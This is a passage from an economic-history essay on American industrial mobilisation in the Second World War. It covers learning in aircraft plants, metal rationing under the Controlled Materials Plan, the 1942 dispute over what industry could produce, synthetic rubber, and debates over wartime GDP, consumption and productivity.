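Many aircraft plants followed the learning curve closely, but this does not prove that producing more planes made a plant more efficient. Procurement officers wanted planes quickly and presumably sent orders to factories that were already doing well. Consistent with this, Ilzetzki shows in an earlier draft that production lines with more accumulated output had already been more productive than others during the previous twelve months.

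To get around the problem, he used monthly reports that manufacturers had to file with the Army Air Forces. They cover 61 plants and 83 aircraft models, in 204 combinations of plant and model. Each plant reported the hours of direct labour in the last plane it delivered that month, including work done by feeder plants. It also reported its floor space, number of shifts and weekly hours per worker. Output is counted in planes rather than dollars, so price changes cannot be mistaken for changes in productivity.

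Ilzetzki then looked for orders that did not depend on how well a particular plant was run. He sorted aircraft into six broad types, such as bombers, fighters and transports, and predicted demand at each plant from the national output of each type, excluding the plant's own. He reasoned that commanders chose the ratio of fighters to bombers for military reasons. In August 1943, for example, the Americans lost 60 of 376 bombers in a raid on Schweinfurt, a German town beyond the range of their escort fighters. The losses strengthened the case for sending fighters with the bombers, which meant more work for fighter plants, however well they were run. He compared productivity changes at plants whose type of aircraft was in greater demand with changes at other plants in the same months.

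In the published version, a 1% increase in demand raised a plant's total factor productivity by 0.50% after twelve months. The estimate for planes per hour worked is almost identical. The 2023 draft had put both at about a third of a percent. These effects are large, but they depend heavily on the method. Relating productivity directly to a plant's actual orders, with the same controls, gives an effect of 0.015%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Ilzetzki suggests that officials sometimes steered orders towards areas with spare labour, where plants may have been less productive, and that this would hide the true effect. That is plausible, but the finding then depends on the assumption that strategy alone decided the mix of aircraft. That assumption would fail if, for example, a technical advance made all fighters easier to build and the services therefore ordered more of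 them.

Productivity responded more strongly to demand in plants that were already busy. Ilzetzki measured how busy a plant was by calculating its actual hours of work as a percentage of the hours it would have worked if the first shift's full workforce had worked around the clock. The median plant reached 52% at the end of 1942, against a peacetime norm of around 35%. A 1% increase in demand raised total factor productivity by 0.27% in the half of plants that were less busy early in the war, and by about 0.50% in the busier half.

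To explain the difference, Ilzetzki uses a simple model of a plant:

output = *z* × (hours per worker × workers)^(2/3) × (use of capital × capital)^(1/3)

A plant that cannot quickly add workers or machines has to meet new orders by working the ones it has harder or by raising total factor productivity, *z*. Working them harder becomes steadily more expensive, partly because overtime cost 1.5 times as much as normal time. The model assumes that the cost of running the plant's capital is proportional to U/(1 − U), where U is the share of the week it is in use, so a small increase in use costs 1.8 times as much at 52% as at 35%. Better methods also cost money to introduce, but mostly once. A busy plant therefore has much more to gain from them than a quiet one, and Ilzetzki calls the result "learning by necessity".

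Evidence of what plants did fits this account. Newspaper reports and company records suggest that plants with high demand were more likely to adopt assembly-line methods, but only if they were also short of capacity. The busier plants also passed more work to feeder plants when demand rose. Rising demand increased absence less where workers already had long hours. In January 1943, workers at North American's Kansas City plant were absent 8.2% of the time. To reduce absence, the company gave war bonds for good attendance and changed the shifts to allow more time off. By 1945 the average was 3.2%.

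The evidence for a difference between busy and quiet plants is weaker than the evidence for the average effect. The busier plants were also older. The difference remains when Ilzetzki controls for age, but predicted demand is then only weakly related to actual demand. When plants are weighted by output, the difference in total factor productivity is slightly larger but too imprecisely estimated to distinguish from zero.

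In *Discussion*, Chodorow-Reich (2021) raised other objections to an earlier draft. He asked where to draw the line between using a plant harder and making it more productive. If a company rearranges its assembly line to take up less room and so fits in a second team, this could count as fuller use of the building or as a better method. He also pointed out that production, productivity and predicted demand all change slowly from month to month, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. He therefore suggested controlling for each plant's cumulative output to distinguish the new effect from ordinary learning by doing.

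The published version includes that control, and the effect on total factor productivity falls only from 0.50% to 0.44%. This is a good but incomplete answer, because Ilzetzki concedes in the 2023 draft that once earlier production is held constant, a rise in current output is almost the same thing as a rise in cumulative output. He does not claim to have disproved learning by doing. On Chodorow-Reich's first question, the estimates account for the number of shifts, and plants ran fewer hours after 1942 while productivity rose, so longer hours cannot explain the gains. It remains unclear how to classify the gain from rearranging an assembly line, but the classification hardly matters to someone who wants more planes from the same building and workforce.

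All these estimates compare aircraft plants with each other, so they do not show whether the industry's gains caused losses in other industries. Productivity in manufacturing as a whole was falling at the time.

Whether another industry would respond the same way depends partly on its contracts and methods. The government repaid most aircraft makers' costs and added a fixed fee per plane, so a company earned little by cutting costs. Ilzetzki argues that ordinary fixed-price contracts would give a stronger incentive. On the other hand, aircraft makers in 1940 could borrow methods that car factories had used for decades, and high demand may only have sped up a change that was already due. An industry that already runs modern assembly lines has no such stock of proven methods to borrow.

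## Materials, rubber and the 1942 dispute over what American industry could make

Aircraft plants, shipyards, and tank and ammunition factories competed for the same metals. Giving military buyers priority over civilians could not settle this competition, because so many of the orders were military.

### Ratings that everyone had

Before Pearl Harbor, officials tried to rank contracts by urgency, giving each a letter from A to C and a number from 1 to 10. Manufacturers had to fill the higher-rated orders first. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes how the ratings became less effective. An official who rated a contract A-1 avoided blame if it ran late. Main contractors could also rate their orders to suppliers, and they tended to choose A-1 as well. In November 1941 officials split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later they added still higher ratings,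 up to AAA. People called this "priorities inflation". An A-1 rating became little more than permission to look for materials, or a "hunting license".

The method itself was weak because it ranked orders without limiting how many could share the top rank. If a mill could supply 100 tons and had A-1 orders for 150, it could not tell from the ratings which 50 tons to leave out.

Outright bans were more effective. *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* (Losman, Kyriakopoulos and Ahalt) describes limitation orders, which stopped firms from making particular civilian goods, and material orders, which barred the use of essential materials in other products, such as chrome in cars. The last wartime car left the assembly line on 10 February 1942. According to Gropman, the car industry had used 80% of the country's rubber, 13% of its copper and about 10% of its aluminium.

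Military contractors still took more materials than they needed, despite the bans on civilian goods. According to the Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946), a staff study in September 1942 found that stocks of materials had grown faster since 1939 than sales justified. The study attributed this to several causes, including reliance on priority ratings and loans from the armed services that encouraged contractors to stock up.

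The War Production Board, the civilian agency in charge of war production from January 1942, then tried to decide how much material each factory could buy. Under its Production Requirements Plan, manufacturers applied to the Board by reporting their contracts and stocks. The Board had too few staff to process the applications in time, and it could not tell whether a supplier was making more parts than the final product needed.

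### Rationing steel, copper and aluminium

On 2 November 1942 the Board announced a replacement, the Controlled Materials Plan, which rationed only three metals. Its designer was Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker. The plan worked in quarterly rounds:

1. Factories worked out how much of each metal went into one unit of their product. Suppliers passed these figures up to the main contractors, who added their own and sent the total to the agency that was buying the weapons.
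2. Seven agencies, including the War Department, the Navy, the Maritime Commission and an office for civilian supplies, told the Board how much metal their programmes required.
3. The Board compared these requests with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment. An agency that received less than it had asked for had to shrink its programme.
4. The agencies divided their allotments among the main contractors, who kept what they needed and passed the rest down to their suppliers.
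5. Each share carried an allotment number, which worked as a ration ticket. A factory sent the number to the mill with its order, and the mill reported its shipments to the Board.

Firms that sold standard parts to many customers got their tickets directly from the Board. Cheating could bring a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

A ticket, unlike a rating, specified a quantity, so the Board could compare the total it handed out with what the mills could make. For the last quarter of 1943, the agencies asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel against an expected supply of 15.4 million. The Board allotted 16.7 million, more than the expected supply, perhaps to keep pressure on the mills.

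Many historians have credited the plan with the American production surge. Eliot Janeway's influential 1951 account noted that munitions output rose from over $30 billion in 1942 to nearly $60 billion in 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff checked the monthly figures and found that output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak by July 1943, when the plan became compulsory after a trial that began in April. In their statistical tests, growth in total munitions output sped up in January 1942 and slowed in late 1943 or early 1944, with no break in between.

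They also found that in the third quarter of 1943, agencies passed on to contractors only 93% of the ration tickets they had received for carbon steel. Hoarding may explain some of the gap, but people rarely leave ration tickets unused for something they badly need, so the shortage seems to have largely passed by then. Copper output peaked in June 1943 and aluminium output in October, and both then fell because orders fell.

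The timing makes it very unlikely that the plan caused the surge. It may still have reduced waste, although output of munitions per ton of steel had been rising steadily before it started. Landon-Lane and Rockoff instead compare the mobilisation to a gold rush, in which high prices and nearly riskless contracts drew in firms and workers, and output grew as fast as plants could be built. This explains the speed of the response better than the plan does. But those incentives set no limit on the total volume of contracts, and in 1942 the government was ordering more than the country could make.

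### The feasibility dispute

In January 1942 President Roosevelt called for 60,000 planes that year and 125,000 the next, with similar increases in tanks, guns and merchant ships. Donald Nelson, the former Sears executive who ran the War Production Board, set up a small Planning Committee to check whether the programme was possible. The economist Robert Nathan chaired the committee, and Simon Kuznets, who had pioneered the measurement of American national income, led its research.

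Nathan's committee began with the size of the whole economy. In February, it expected a national income of $105–110 billion for 1942 and concluded that the country could produce $40 billion of munitions and military construction, on top of about $7 billion for the forces' pay and food. Together these would take about 44% of national income. For 1943, it expected an income of $125 billion and put the limit at $60 billion for munitions and military construction, plus $10 billion for pay and food.

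By March, the armed services and other agencies had set goals of $62 billion for 1942 and $110 billion for 1943, not counting pay and food. The 1943 goal was 88% of the national income the committee expected. Nathan pointed out that, counting all war spending, the 1942 goals came to $75 billion, an average of $6.25 billion a month. Spending had started the year at $2.5 billion a month, so it would have had to reach about $10 billion a month by December, which he thought quite impossible.

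On 16 March the committee advised Nelson to cut the goals to about $40 billion and $60 billion. It also asked for a halt to contracts for new factories, since many would use up steel and machine tools in 1942 without adding much output in time. The committee made these proposals because it expected an impossible programme to break down in unplanned ways, as firms spread scarce metal over many half-finished products, not because it wanted a smaller war effort.

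The goals stayed too high, and in August Kuznets wrote a longer analysis. He found that each procurement agency set its own targets and that nobody was responsible for the total. He and Nathan wanted a high-ranking body to weigh strategy, production and social needs together.

Lieutenant General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply services, objected that the Army would have to recalculate its whole supply programme, although he admitted that the 1942 goals would probably be met three months late. Time's *Here Comes The Army* described Somervell and Nelson as also struggling over who would be the real boss of war production.

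In October Kuznets proposed a limit of $75 billion for 1943, against goals that were now $97 billion, including work left over from 1942. Aircraft, merchant ships and aid to allies would stay at $49 billion, while everything else would fall from $48 billion to $26 billion, mostly through cuts to construction and equipment for the ground army. The committee argued that a very large army made little sense if there were too few ships to carry it overseas.

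Estimates for individual materials led to the same conclusion as the estimates of national income. Stacy May, the Board's chief statistician, reported shortages of 26% for copper and 14% for aluminium. To ease the Army's resistance, May suggested dropping the demand for a new supreme body. Kuznets offered to extend the schedules by three months instead of formally reducing the goals, and he thought the extension would work equally well.

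On 13 October the War Production Board resolved that the programme greatly exceeded the country's productive capacity and asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to review it. The military then reduced its plans for 1943, but the goal was still ambitious. According to Time, Nelson's report on 1942 put that year's war production at $59 billion and the target for 1943 at $106 billion. These totals evidently include more than munitions and construction.

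The table compares some of the goals with the planners' estimates and the results. The munitions figures leave out construction and new plants, and are only roughly comparable because the result is valued at 1943 costs.

| | Goal | What planners thought possible | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munitions, 1942 | $47.7 billion | $34.4 billion | $31.6 billion |
| Military aircraft, 1943 | 125,000 | no more than 112,000 | 85,433 |
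| Merchant ships, 1943 (dead-weight tons) | 16 million | 16 million, given enough steel plate | 19.3 million |

Even the sceptics were too optimistic about munitions and aircraft. The results for 1943 are weaker evidence than those for 1942, because the services had scaled back their orders by then, which limited what factories could deliver. The aircraft count also does not reflect the shift to heavier planes.

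Historians disagree about how much the dispute mattered. Edelstein (2001), in *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II*, argues that Kuznets and Nathan immediately affected war spending in 1942 and 1943, and that the limit they identified, the standard of living civilians would accept, shaped the American economy for the rest of the war. Gropman agrees that many military demands were unrealistic but thinks Nelson underestimated industry. Nelson doubted that industry could equip forces of 10.8 million people, but it eventually supplied over a million more than that. These views are compatible if the planners were right about how fast output could rise but too cautious about the size of the force it could eventually support. Landon-Lane and Rockoff give central direction little credit for the surge, but the cut in the programme may be one reason metal was no longer scarce when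 their evidence on unused tickets begins.

### Building a synthetic rubber industry

Rubber was a different problem because war with Japan cut off the Far Eastern plantations that had supplied most American rubber. *The U.S. Economy in WWII as a Model* (Rockoff, 2016) reports that by 1945 the country was using only about 14% as much natural rubber as in 1941.

Chemists already knew how to make substitutes for natural rubber. Manufacturers had produced good tyres from neoprene, an American synthetic, as early as 1934, but natural rubber was so cheap that tyre companies saw no reason to invest. The German company I.G. Farben had invented a rival material, Buna-S, and its American partner, Standard Oil, had worked out how to make it on an industrial scale.

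Choosing between the processes for making synthetic rubber took most of 1942, and Standard Oil's attempt to protect its patent rights caused further delay. Roosevelt appointed a committee under Bernard Baruch, who had directed American war industry in the First World War, and in September 1942 it settled on Buna-S. Officials could get butadiene, one of the main ingredients of Buna-S, by building new plants or converting existing oil refineries. In August they were considering cancelling some contracts for new plants because of the conversions.

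Once they had settled these questions, construction went quickly. Standard Oil had a butadiene plant running by May 1943, eight months after the committee reported. By 1944, between two and three years after Pearl Harbor, synthetic rubber had made up for the lost natural rubber.

Until then the country had to use less. The government rationed tyres, and it rationed petrol partly to reduce tyre wear. The recycling industry supplied a roughly constant amount of reclaimed rubber throughout the war, though the amount rose in 1943 to about 16% above the 1941 level. The famous public drives for old tyres and rubber mats contributed only modestly, and Rockoff thinks they mainly helped morale.

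The new rubber plants competed with other programmes for equipment. May warned in October 1942 that reaching the aircraft goal would require taking tools and components from programmes such as synthetic rubber, a diversion he considered unjustified. The rubber programme's speed depended on chemistry that others had worked out before the war. Rockoff makes the same point about most large wartime projects, with the atomic bomb as the exception, and warns against expecting similar speed where the technology does not yet exist.

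### Few goods fell below their prewar supply

The loss of rubber was unusual. Rockoff finds that nearly all commodities were available in larger amounts than the country had produced or imported before the war. Silk was another exception, and nylon replaced it in parachutes. Civilians got somewhat less sugar and coffee because the ships that had carried them were needed for the war. Civilians ate more meat than before, but the government rationed it because people wanted to buy still more at the controlled price.

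Most wartime shortages were therefore shortages relative to demand. The same was true of metals. Losman and colleagues reproduce official output indexes, in which 1939 is 100:

| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives and ammunition | 140 | 424 | 2,167 | 3,803 | 2,033 |
| Shipbuilding | 159 | 375 | 1,091 | 1,815 | 1,710 |
| Aluminium | 126 | 189 | 318 | 561 | 474 |
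| Rubber products | 109 | 144 | 152 | 202 | 206 |
| Steel | 131 | 171 | 190 | 202 | 197 |

Shipbuilding could grow eighteenfold while steel output only doubled because shipyards had used little of the country's steel before the war and took a larger share as other users gave up some of theirs. The materials that grew fastest had, like the weapons, started small. Rockoff gives wartime increases of 6.9-fold for aluminium and 72-fold for magnesium. Steel was already an enormous industry, so officials had to rely much more on allocating the existing supply.

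The government paid copper companies a premium of 17 cents a pound on output above a quota, instead of raising the price of all copper. In 1943 the premiums covered about 21% of supply and cost almost $25 million. Losman and colleagues report an estimate that paying a higher price for all copper would have cost $138 million more.

### How the binding input changed

Hacker (2025), in *Arsenal of Democracy*, attributes the expansion largely to the country's existing industrial base, but notes that the country still had to produce much more steel, aluminium, rubber and energy. National totals for such materials can hide which input is limiting production. In October 1942 factories were short of both aluminium and the equipment to forge and extrude it into aircraft parts. Thomas Blaisdell, another member of the Planning Committee, warned that annual figures looked too favourable because they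 counted metal that would arrive only late in the year.

Agencies could also exaggerate a shortage. In August 1942 the Maritime Commission said a monthly ration of 368,800 tons of steel plate would make its 1943 goal impossible. The Planning Committee's executive director calculated that 400,000 tons would be enough if the yards used up their stocks, spread construction more evenly over the year and stopped allowing 75 tons of waste for every Liberty ship. Aircraft officials kept what later writers called a "double set of books", overstating how much aluminium they needed to get a larger allotment.

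When one shortage eased, another input usually became the limit. In March 1942 the planners expected enough workers overall, though perhaps not with the right skills or in the right places. By late 1944 textile mills, coal mines, foundries and most aircraft plants were short of men. Shipyards that had waited for steel plate in 1942 were limited in 1944 mainly by engines, skilled labour and management. By the time aluminium was plentiful, the Army Air Forces were short of pilots rather than planes.

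## American GDP and living standards during the war

The American economy grew very fast even as officials dealt with one shortage after another. On Harrison's figures, real GDP rose by 87% between 1938 and 1944, or about 11% a year, so the American weapons industry was multiplying inside an economy that was also growing. The table shows Harrison's GDP estimates beside unemployment figures from Rockoff. Work relief means jobs that federal agencies created for the unemployed, such as planting trees in national parks.

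| Year | Real GDP (billion dollars at 1990 prices) | Growth | Unemployed (% of labour force) | On work relief (% of labour force) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 800 | – | – | – |
| 1939 | 869 | 8.6% | 11.3 | 5.9 |
| 1940 | 943 | 8.5% | 9.5 | 5.1 |
| 1941 | 1,094 | 16.0% | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 1942 | 1,235 | 12.9% | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 1943 | 1,399 | 13.3% | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 1944 | 1,499 | 7.1% | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| 1945 | 1,474 | –1.7% | 1.9 | 0.0 |

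The US was in recession in 1938, so growth measured from that year starts from a low base. Conversable Economist's *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023) notes that manufacturing output doubled between 1933 and 1937, fell steeply, and then doubled again between 1938 and 1941, almost entirely before Pearl Harbor. But the starting year makes little difference to average GDP growth up to 1944, which was 11% to 12% a year whether measured from 1938, 1939 or 1941.

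### How much growth could slack supply?

The usual explanation for such growth is slack, the unemployed workers and idle plant that a country can use without taking them from other production. The share of the labour force that was unemployed or on work relief fell from 17.2% in 1939 to 1.2% in 1944. The share in ordinary jobs or in uniform therefore rose from 82.8% to 98.8%, an increase of 19%. If each of the additional people had produced as much as the average worker, output would also have risen by 19%, but it rose by 72%. For 1941 to 1944, the same calculation gives 10%, but output grew by 37%.

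By this crude estimate, the unemployed account for only about a quarter of the growth. The estimate leaves out idle machinery and short working weeks, which let people who already had jobs produce more, but it also counts relief workers as having produced nothing before.

Mason and Bossie (2020), in *Public Spending as an Engine of Growth and Equality*, quote a breakdown by Rockoff, which they call very rough, of the nearly 80% growth in American GDP between 1939 and 1944. Higher employment, longer hours and higher total factor productivity each contributed 20 percentage points. Workers moving to more productive industries contributed 10 points, as did new plant and equipment.

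Many of the new workers had not been looking for jobs. Mason and Bossie estimate that the armed forces, war factories and civilian government absorbed about 13 million people. About 5 million had been unemployed or on work relief, some 8 million, many of them women, had been outside the labour force, and fewer than a million left farming. The average working week in manufacturing also rose, from 38.1 hours in 1940 to 45.2 in 1944. An unemployment rate therefore understates how much labour a country can find in an emergency. But unlike hiring the unemployed, using this extra labour meant that people gave up schooling, retirement, unpaid work at home or rest.

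The timing also limits how much of the growth slack can explain. Rockoff (1995) argues in *From Plowshares to Swords* that unemployed resources were important before the United States entered the war and relatively unimportant afterwards. Rockoff's later paper notes that the 1941 unemployment rate of 6.0% was typical of a postwar recession. Some of the disagreement over how close the country was to full employment by 1941 probably arises because official statistics of the time counted relief workers as unemployed.

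Rockoff doubts that slack was an advantage for every kind of production. In peacetime, the owner of a closed factory is easier to persuade to make something new than the owner of a busy one. But once the government had taken over the financial risk, a busy factory had the advantage that its managers and workers were already in place. Car executives used this argument before Pearl Harbor to resist partial conversion. It was self-serving, as Rockoff says, but it had some logic.

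Economists also measure slack through the multiplier, the amount by which GDP rises for each extra dollar of government spending. A multiplier below 1 means that the spending displaces some private activity. The following estimates come from a column on the economics site VoxEU. Gordon and Krenn (2010) put the multiplier at 1.8 while the economy had unused capacity and at 0.88 once manufacturing had reached its limits in the second half of 1941. Barro (1981) estimated about 0.6 for the war as a whole, and Brunet (2017) suggested about 0.3.

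These low figures seem to conflict with the figures for total production. In *Guns and Ice Cream*, Mason calculates that between 1939 and 1944 annual military production rose by 80% of prewar GDP, while civilian production fell by less than 4% of prewar GDP. Total production therefore rose by about 95 cents for each extra dollar of military production.

The estimates differ because Mason compares 1944 with 1939, while a multiplier compares 1944 with what would have happened without the war. If Barro's multiplier of 0.6 is right, the extra military output accounts for 48 percentage points of the growth, and the other 28 or so would have come anyway, at about 5% a year. Growth at that rate is possible for an economy recovering from a depression. Mason thinks such a recovery was far from certain, because real income per head had grown by less than 2% in the whole decade to 1939 and few people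 at the time expected a boom. Nobody can settle this, but it matters little for the war economy, because the resources were available in either case and the government took nearly all of the increase.

### What counts as output, and at what price

In *Wartime Prosperity?*, Higgs (1992) argues that economists have misread the wartime statistics by treating a command economy as a market. His simplest example is the fall in unemployment. Between 1940 and 1944, the number of unemployed people, including those on work relief, fell by 7.45 million, while the armed forces grew by 10.87 million. Conscription on this scale would have eliminated unemployment under almost any economic theory. The share of the labour force, including soldiers, that worked outside defence fell from 82% in the 1940 fiscal year to 58% in 1943.

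Higgs objects to the prices used to calculate wartime GDP. Statisticians can add bombers to bread because market prices give some indication of what buyers would give up for each. During the war the government was almost the only buyer of weapons and controlled the prices of the materials in them. It also set the pay of soldiers, most of them conscripts, and GDP counts their services at what the government paid. Higgs argues that without market prices, any total is more or less arbitrary.

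Official estimates of wartime growth differ widely. Real GNP was 73% higher in 1944 than in 1939 according to a Commerce Department series published in 1975, and 93% higher according to the department's 1990 version. Simon Kuznets, who had helped lead the feasibility studies at the War Production Board, thought even estimates like the lower one were too high. He criticised the department for correcting too little for wartime inflation and for mishandling the fall in weapon prices relative to other prices, an instance of the index-number problem.

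Higgs sets the rival series side by side. In the table, each gives real GNP with 1939 as 100.

| Series | 1941 | 1943 | 1944 | 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, 1990 | 127 | 178 | 193 | 153 |
| Commerce Department, 1975 | 126 | 161 | 173 | 149 |
| Kuznets, estimate made during the war | 126 | 149 | – | – |
| Kuznets, revised after the war | 122 | 133 | 136 | 151 |
| Kuznets, peacetime definition | 122 | 118 | 122 | 147 |
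| Higgs, without any military spending | 119 | 102 | 105 | 145 |

Kuznets's revised series allows for overpriced weapons and leaves out the pay and upkeep of the armed forces. His deflator was 13.4% above the official one in 1944. Applying that difference alone to the 1975 series would lower its 1944 figure from 173 to about 152. A little over half of the gap between the two series therefore seems to come from prices, and the rest from what Kuznets left out.

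The last two rows use narrower definitions of output. Kuznets's peacetime definition counts only consumer goods and additions to capital, including durable weapons and military buildings. Higgs excludes those military items too, because he sees defence as a cost of keeping a society safe, not something people consume. By his measure, output in 1943 was 14% below its 1941 level.

Kuznets did not at first apply the peacetime definition of output to the war years. He argued that an economy in a struggle for survival has two purposes, winning the war and supplying its people, and that output should include what serves either. That seems the right choice for measuring how fast production can expand, because a series that leaves out bombers cannot show how many resources the country put into them. Higgs's series is better evidence of how well people lived than of how fast production grew. Higgs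 himself describes the physical output as awesome, with 86,338 tanks and 297,000 aircraft in five years.

Even Kuznets's revised series implies growth of 36% in five years, or 6.3% a year, which is a little over half the pace of the official figures but still fast. Estimates for 1944 range from 136 to 193 (1939 = 100), which is too wide to support an argument that depends on a precise American growth rate.

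The two official output series fall by 12% and 19% between 1945 and 1946, which would normally mean a depression. But unemployment averaged only 4.0% in 1946, and households bought far more than they had a year earlier. This suggests that the official fall mainly reflects soldiers going home and weapons factories closing.

### Consumption with two deflators

In official figures, total consumption rose by about 4% to 5% between 1941 and 1944. Population grew by more than 1% a year, so consumption per head hardly changed. Higgs argues that price controls made official inflation figures too low, and that consumption per head actually fell. Shopkeepers who could not raise prices could sell worse goods instead, and some sellers ignored the controls.

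In 1944, American consumption per head in current dollars was 153.0, with 1939 as 100. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, historians of American money, put the price level at 150.0 on the same scale. Dividing the first figure by the second gives real consumption per head of 102.0, or 2% more than in 1939. Friedman and Schwartz thought the official index understated prices by 7.7% that year, which implies an official level of about 139.3. Using the official level instead gives real consumption per head of 109.8.

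The next table repeats the calculation with two more estimates of how much too low official prices were, one by Geofrey Mills and Rockoff and the other by Kuznets. The calculation assumes that all four deflators agreed before the war.

| Deflator | Official prices too low in 1944 by | Consumption per head in 1944 (1939 = 100) | Change from 1940 | Change from 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | – | 109.8 | +5% | +1% |
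| Mills and Rockoff | 4.9% | 104.7 | 0% | –4% |
| Friedman and Schwartz | 7.7% | 102.0 | –2% | –6% |
| Kuznets | 13.4% | 96.8 | –7% | –11% |

The choice of base year matters about as much as the choice of deflator. Consumption had jumped in 1941, when incomes were rising and shops still had cars and refrigerators to sell. Higgs usually compares the war with 1941 and finds that consumption fell, while Mason compares it with 1940 and finds a rise of 5% using the official figures. According to Mason, Rockoff's preferred estimate also shows a modest rise over those years.

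Higgs's own figures only partly support the VoxEU column's statement that consumption per head, after correction, was lower throughout the war than in 1940. In the series he calculates with the Friedman–Schwartz deflator, consumption per head was the same in 1942 as in 1940, about 2% lower in 1943 and 1944, and 2% higher in 1945.

All three corrected deflators cover the whole economy, so none is ideal for measuring real consumption. Higgs thinks they probably still understate the rise in consumer prices, because they include weapons, whose prices rose much less than those of civilian goods. He dismisses the estimate by Mills and Rockoff as too small to be credible. Rockoff agrees that the official statistics are misleading, and takes the number of rival corrections as a sign of how hard the problem is.

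Counting goods avoids the need for price deflators. Mason reports that civilians bought about 5% more shoes a year in 1942–44 than in 1941, despite rationing. Meat consumption rose from 142 pounds per person in 1940 to 154 in 1944. Butter consumption fell and ice cream consumption rose. These figures are more consistent with stable consumption of basics than with a steep fall, but they don't account for changes in quality, which are harder to measure.

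Incomes also became much more equal during the war. The best-paid tenth of Americans received 45% of income in 1940 and 33% in 1945. If average consumption stayed about level over this period, most households outside the top tenth probably consumed more than before. Higgs accepts that many people at the bottom were better off, including Black workers who left the rural South for factory jobs in the North and West.

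### What people could not buy

Consumers lost the most in durable goods. The government banned sales of new cars from 1 January 1942 (Field 2018, *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*). People needed a special permit to buy the 520,000 cars that dealers still held, and manufacturers did not resume production until October 1945. Production of refrigerators, washing machines, cookers and vacuum cleaners also stopped. Televisions had reached the market in 1939, but making them was illegal from April 1942 to August 1945.

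Builders put up very little new housing, though millions of people were moving to work in war factories. The Pacific coast gained 1.8 million people from other regions between April 1940 and November 1943. Rent controls kept housing cheap for those who had it, but landlords responded by putting off repairs.

Rationing covered petrol, fuel oil, shoes, meat, sugar, coffee, cheese, milk and processed foods. Much of the pressure to ration came from higher incomes, since civilian wages and salaries rose by 170% between 1940 and 1944, according to Mason.

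Sellers evaded the controls in ways that price indexes could hardly capture. Chocolate makers shrank their bars and used cheaper ingredients. Clothing manufacturers stopped making their cheapest lines, which earned them little, so poorer customers had to buy more expensive ones. Officials called this "forced uptrading". In both cases, each item might still sell at its legal price. Some butchers sold meat without ration coupons in illegal shops known as "meat easies", after the speakeasies that had sold alcohol under Prohibition.

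Higgs argues persuasively that even if consumption per head did not fall, people were giving up more time and safety to get it. Civilian employment rose from 47.6% of the population aged 14 and over in 1940 to 57.9% in 1944, night shifts became much more common, and disabling injuries per hour worked in manufacturing rose by over 30% between 1940 and 1943. But many of these workers had spent years looking for work, and Higgs too thinks that civilians were probably better off on average than they had been in the 1930s.

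Private investment fell much further than consumption by any estimate. Higgs reports that it dropped by 64% in real terms between 1941 and 1943 and stayed at or below 55% of its 1941 level until the war ended. He argues that military production displaced both consumer goods and capital goods.

Mason and Bossie reply that government investment replaced some of the lost private investment. The government paid for two-thirds of the investment in manufacturing plant and equipment between July 1940 and June 1945. By one estimate they cite, about a quarter of all private manufacturing capital in the late 1940s was plant and equipment that the government had built and then transferred to companies. In 1947 about half the country's aluminium came from such plants. This answers Higgs for manufacturing, but investment in factories did not provide the housing people needed.

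The dispute over consumption is therefore narrower than it looks. Even with Kuznets's deflator, consumption per head in 1944 was only 11% below its prewar peak, while the war took more than 40% of output. American consumers mostly gave up new cars, new houses and the income growth they might otherwise have had, rather than much of their ordinary consumption. A country that started with less slack, or could not postpone investment, would have to cut consumption more to achieve the same surge.

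### Did the war make the economy more productive?

Robert Gordon, in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), argues that the war raised American productivity permanently. He says manufacturers learned to produce efficiently under pressure and, because "people do not forget", used what they had learned to make civilian goods after the war. Companies in every part of manufacturing had made weapons or weapon parts, so the lessons should have spread widely.

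Gordon estimates that total factor productivity grew by 3.4% a year in the 1940s and 1.8% in the 1930s. Field (2017), in *The Impact of World War II on the Growth of U.S. Potential*, objects to measuring from 1940, when the economy was still well below capacity. Productivity tends to rise in any recovery, as businesses make fuller use of the workers and machines they have, so the 1940s figure includes some growth that came from recovery rather than technical progress. Field instead compares 1929, 1941 and 1948, when the economy was closer to its potential.

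His calculation for manufacturing subtracts the growth of labour and capital from the growth of output, with weights of 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for capital:

productivity growth = output growth − 0.7 × labour growth − 0.3 × capital growth

| Growth per year | 1929–41 | 1941–48 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 4.43% | 1.98% |
| Labour | 1.22% | 1.94% |
| Capital | 1.11% | 3.90% |
| Total factor productivity | 3.25% | –0.55% |

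Estimates of the capital stock in these years are uncertain because so much of it passed from the government to private owners. But output per hour of labour, which does not depend on those estimates, grew by only 0.04% a year between 1941 and 1948. If wartime methods had made factories in general much more efficient, some of the gain should have appeared by then.

Field accepts that plants making ships and aircraft improved rapidly. He divides what they could have learned into three kinds. Gains in making a particular model were large, but factories stopped making most of those models in 1945. Gains in making aircraft quickly and in large numbers were moderate, and the country never needed to do it again on that scale. American factories built over 18,000 B-24 bombers but only 742 B-52s, the main heavy bomber of the following decades. He finds hardly any gains that applied to manufacturing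 in general.

The industries that made ships, aircraft and other transport equipment apart from cars produced 2.2% of manufacturing output in 1941, 20.7% in 1944 and 2.7% in 1948. Much of what they made ended up as scrap. Crews flew tens of thousands of surplus aircraft to bases in Arizona, where workers cut them up and melted them into aluminium ingots.

Productivity in the private economy outside farming rose by 1.29% a year between 1941 and 1948. The gains came mainly from shops and wholesalers, railways, and gas and electricity companies, which had received little new capital during the war and had to manage with what they had. Field suggests their improvements lasted because their work changed less when peace came.

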